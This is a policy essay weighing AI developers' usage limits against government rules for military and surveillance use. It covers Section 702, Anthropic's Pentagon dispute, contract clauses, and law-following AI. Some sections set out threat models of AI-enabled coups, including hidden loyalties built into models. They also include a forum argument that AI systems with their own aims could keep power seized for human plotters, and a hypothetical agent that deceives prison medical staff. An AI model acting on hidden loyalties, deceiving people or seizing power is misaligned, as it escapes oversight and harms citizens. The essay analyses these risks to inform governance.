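The ACLU and CDT show how broadly the executive branch can read a legal term when it does the interpreting. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies "target" foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The agencies have nearly 300,000 targets and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who write to a target. Officials call the Americans' messages "incidental", keep them for years and let analysts search them without a warrant. A contract that barred only intentional surveillance of Americans might permit all of this.

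Companies also interpret their own words. ACLU and CDT cite a newspaper report that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the surveillance act, which may include Americans' private communications. If so, Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance did not cover one of the largest collections of those communications.

Government lawyers also sometimes refuse to approve programmes they consider unlawful. In 2004 Jack Goldsmith and other Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of StellarWind, the secret surveillance programme begun after the attacks of September 2001, was unlawful. They prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the programme. By then it had run for more than two years on an earlier lawyer's approval, and newspapers did not reveal it until late 2005.

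Rozenshtein suggested in the podcast that OpenAI might sincerely believe a Pentagon guideline protects it, while the Pentagon is content because it can change the guideline. Gantt replies, in effect, that companies' rules are no more stable. He writes that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise Anthropic's terms, and he quotes Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, on why the company stopped making "unilateral commitments" in its scaling policy while competitors raced ahead.

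Both are right that promises change easily, but that is a reason to have two of them. If a developer keeps its own ban on political profiling, an analyst can use the model for it only after both the company and the government give way, whereas if the developer defers to the government, only the government has to. Two promises give less than twice the protection of one, because the government can put pressure on the company, as it did with Anthropic.

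Secrecy hides breaches in ordinary criminal cases as well as in intelligence work. ACLU and CDT describe "parallel construction", in which investigators recreate a trail of evidence from another source so that the defendant never learns of the original surveillance. A developer would be even less likely to learn of it. Gantt uses secrecy to argue against developer safeguards, partly because Anthropic cannot monitor Claude on classified systems. He adds that federal judges would be deeply reluctant to order a president to stop using AI in a military operation. Secrecy therefore undermines a contract limit nearly as much as it undermines a directive. It is a better argument for safeguards inside the model, which work without monitoring, than for contract limits.

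### Using AI to seize power

The fourth premise draws on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. The report argues that a coup might no longer depend on the soldiers, police and civil servants who can now refuse to take part, and it identifies three ways advanced AI could cause this. Officials could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a small group could have sole access to superior capabilities in areas such as cyberattack or military planning.

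*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains why police and soldiers restrain a government even when no one is planning a coup. If the government antagonises them too much, or badly harms the communities they come from, they might stop defending it. Automating their work weakens that restraint too, and a state that can predict unrest can shut down protests before they put pressure on it.

A president who lost an election and wanted to stay in office would need to know which generals, judges and state officials would resist, and what he could use against each of them. Today, finding this out might take 300 investigators, lawyers and clerks, any of whom could tell a journalist. With capable AI agents, five trusted aides might do it in a week.

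A presidential memorandum forbids the use of AI to profile people for their political views. The president can revoke it at any time, even in secret, or have a lawyer advise that a profiling project is security vetting and so falls outside the ban. He can also dismiss an inspector general who asks questions. A statute would be harder to get around because he could not repeal it alone, but he might ignore it and expect to be in control before any court ruled. The remaining obstacle would be a model that refused to do the profiling, unless its developer had removed that refusal because the memorandum already banned the practice.

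Many rules work against lesser abuses. An official who misuses a database to look up a former partner can expect punishment from superiors who have no reason to protect him. But self-imposed rules depend on someone higher up wanting to enforce them, so they fail when the abuse comes from the top.

Critics reply that developer safeguards only shift the danger to the developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next system and gradually use it to gather power for themselves. Davidson and colleagues also take this threat seriously, and a developer is the most obvious source of a hidden loyalty in an AI system. If the public relied on a company to restrain the government by refusing its requests, it would be trusting people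 it did not elect and cannot inspect.

How much power a company gains from a safeguard depends on the kind of safeguard. A model that refuses to compile lists of political opponents keeps officials from using it that way without giving the company that use. A remote switch, or the ability to alter a model while the military is using it, gives the company real power over the state. The objection about company power is therefore strong against safeguards that leave the company in control after delivery, and much weaker against narrow refusals that the company publishes, sets before delivery and lets outsiders test. Outsiders would need to test for hidden loyalties either way.

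In another reply, a commenter on the report at LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued that a human coup would make a takeover by AI systems themselves more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check, so a system with aims of its own could keep the power it had seized. This is a response to people who worry about an AI takeover and might regard a human coup as the lesser evil because a person would be in charge. The argument applies only if the systems are untrustworthy, which the plotters would be badly placed to find out.

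The most practical difficulty, Rozenshtein writes, is that the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else if Anthropic holds firm. A president planning a coup would need only one of eight or nine models to comply, so a single developer's refusal would slow him down slightly at best. The coup argument therefore supports a safeguard shared by all suppliers much better than it supports any one company's policy.

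### Deferring only to statutes

A developer could keep each of its limits until Congress has written an equivalent into law. None of the main participants proposes exactly this, but several make similar proposals. Rozenshtein, Gantt and Vinh Nguyen, who assessed NSPM-11 for CFR, all want Congress to set the limits. Daniel Castro, of the think tank ITIF, agrees and also wants the Pentagon to set out a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability, according to ITIF's 2026 post on his article.

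Deferring to statutes works only if one covers the use in question. The plan to profile a million Americans from purchased location records shows how this can fail. ACLU and CDT explain that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from communications and computing companies. It does not apply to data brokers, and the surveillance act does not explicitly regulate purchases. The Pentagon's manual treats purchased data as publicly available and allows staff to collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe it necessary for one of the Pentagon's functions. A developer that deferred only to statutes would therefore have to keep its own ban on this use.

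At present such a developer would keep nearly all its limits, because Congress has not banned officials from using AI for any of the disputed purposes. Under NSPM-11 and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the developer would probably lose its Pentagon business, much as Anthropic did. The rule would become practical only if Congress acted or the largest suppliers adopted it together. Competitors that agree on customer terms have to consider antitrust law.

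Gantt argues that waiting is itself harmful because when a contract quietly protects people, no one protests and no legislator holds a hearing, so the pressure for a real law fades. He points out that the surveillance act of 1978 followed the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. The history of Anthropic's limits fits his argument, since they applied for many months without much public attention, and senators proposed firmer rules after the Pentagon tried to remove the limits.

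But the sudden spread of AI in the military may have prompted the bills as much as the loss of Anthropic's limits did. People would also have had no protection while Congress deliberated. Gantt's argument would be more persuasive if Congress usually acted within a year or two of a scandal. Even after Snowden exposed the phone records programme, Congress took two years to end it.

### Contracts that lapse or reopen

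A developer could also defer to a government rule only while that rule remains in force. Suppose that in early 2025 a developer had agreed to drop its ban on political profiling because the 2024 Framework contained one, with a clause restoring the company's ban if the government withdrew its rule. The company's ban would have returned automatically when NSPM-11 rescinded the Framework on 5 June 2026.

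A weaker clause would only reopen negotiations, and the two sides might have 60 days to agree on new wording. Which rule applies in the meantime is important, because the Pentagon has a reason to negotiate if the old limit stays in force until they agree, but can wait if the new rule applies.

Either clause would work only if the government notified the developer of changes to its rules, including classified ones, so the company would need an employee with a security clearance to receive that notice. The clause would also have to cover new interpretations of the rules. If an agency refused to disclose a secret legal opinion, the company would not know that its clause had taken effect.

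The clause should restore a limit without interrupting the service. A clause that switched off a model in use would very likely conflict with NSPM-11's bar on company control. Even a clause that only restored a limit would meet resistance, because agencies want lasting permissions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes procurement rules under development that would make AI suppliers grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A later change in the rules could not end such rights. The paper is probably referring to GSA's March draft, from which the agency partly retreated in June.

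### Keeping the safeguards inside the model

Another compromise is for the developer to accept "any lawful use" in the contract and rely on trained refusals and filters to limit use. OpenAI's arrangement comes closest to this. It avoids the enforcement problem Gantt raises, because the model can refuse a request without a lawsuit and without anyone at the company seeing it. The Pentagon can also truthfully say that no supplier has a contractual veto.

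The weakness is that a developer whose contract allows every lawful use has given up its grounds for refusing to change the model. The Pentagon can treat a model's refusal as a defect and ask for a version without it. To keep certain refusals, the developer then needs a written right to them, which puts a limit back in the contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a risk, because the majority treated training a model not to perform certain tasks as grounds for excluding its maker.

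Companies may also leave the safeguard out of the government version, where it matters most. Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, compares the model's right to refuse with that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that the constitution does not govern the version Anthropic supplied to the military. A developer that relies on its model's refusals would need to publish which ones the government version keeps and let someone independent test it.

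### Models that refuse illegal orders

The most ambitious proposal is to design AI agents that obey the law themselves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents in sensitive roles, above all in government, should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. By agents they mean systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. Such an agent would be loyal to the official it works for but would refuse illegal instructions. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

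One argument against relying on government rules is that they work partly through fear of punishment. An official who conspires to violate someone's constitutional rights can go to prison, and that threat restrains the people who work under a lawless leader. An AI agent has no such fear. It might avoid crimes that would get its boss into trouble, but it would have no reason to avoid crimes that nobody would discover.

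They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for damages. If an AI agent running the prison had done the same thing, he could not sue the agent, because it is not a "person" under the civil rights statute. If the state were also immune from such suits and the agent had deceived the medical staff, he would have no one to sue.

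The proposal avoids the main objection to developer safeguards because elected legislators, not a company, would have written the standard. It also fits an "any lawful use" clause, since the model would refuse only what the clause already excludes. The Pentagon might still treat such training as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reading, but it would have to explain why it needed a model that would break the law.

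O'Keefe and colleagues want the law itself to impose this duty and to bar agents that cannot demonstrate it from certain government jobs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the government should verify that agents obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving them official power. Possible means of enforcement include letting courts cancel directives that unlawful agents produce, and requiring the government to run agents on chips that accept only certified ones. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of the simpler option of keeping AI agents out of government, because citizens would lose benefits, officials may need trusted AI to check other AI, and foreign governments might not hold back.

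The main objection is that a model cannot settle disputed law, which O'Keefe and colleagues list among their open questions. If the model relied on its own legal reasoning, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them, and millions of copies could make the same mistake at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive, especially in national security, will probably never come before a court, so the model would have little to base a prediction on. If models followed the latest ruling, a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in a day, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a panel of randomly chosen judges for such disputes.

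The objection matters much more for some orders than for others. A law-following model would not need to resolve any difficult question to refuse an order to forge election results or to detain legislators without charge. Military law draws a similar line, since soldiers must obey orders whose legality they doubt but not patently illegal ones, such as an order to commit a crime. But the model would probably comply with an order to profile a million Americans from purchased location records, because the law is unsettled. The Supreme Court has not decided the point, intelligence agencies think the practice is lawful, and civil-liberties lawyers disagree. Law-following AI is therefore a better safeguard against a coup than against the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

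A plotter would also try to make each request look lawful, by dividing the work into harmless pieces or supplying a legal opinion. The opinion is the harder problem because the President, usually through the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. Lawyers in that office approved torture in 2002. A model that accepted their reading would have helped with it, while one that predicted how the courts would rule might have refused.

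O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to refuse a president's interpretation without intruding on his constitutional powers. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on this and the other open questions, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.
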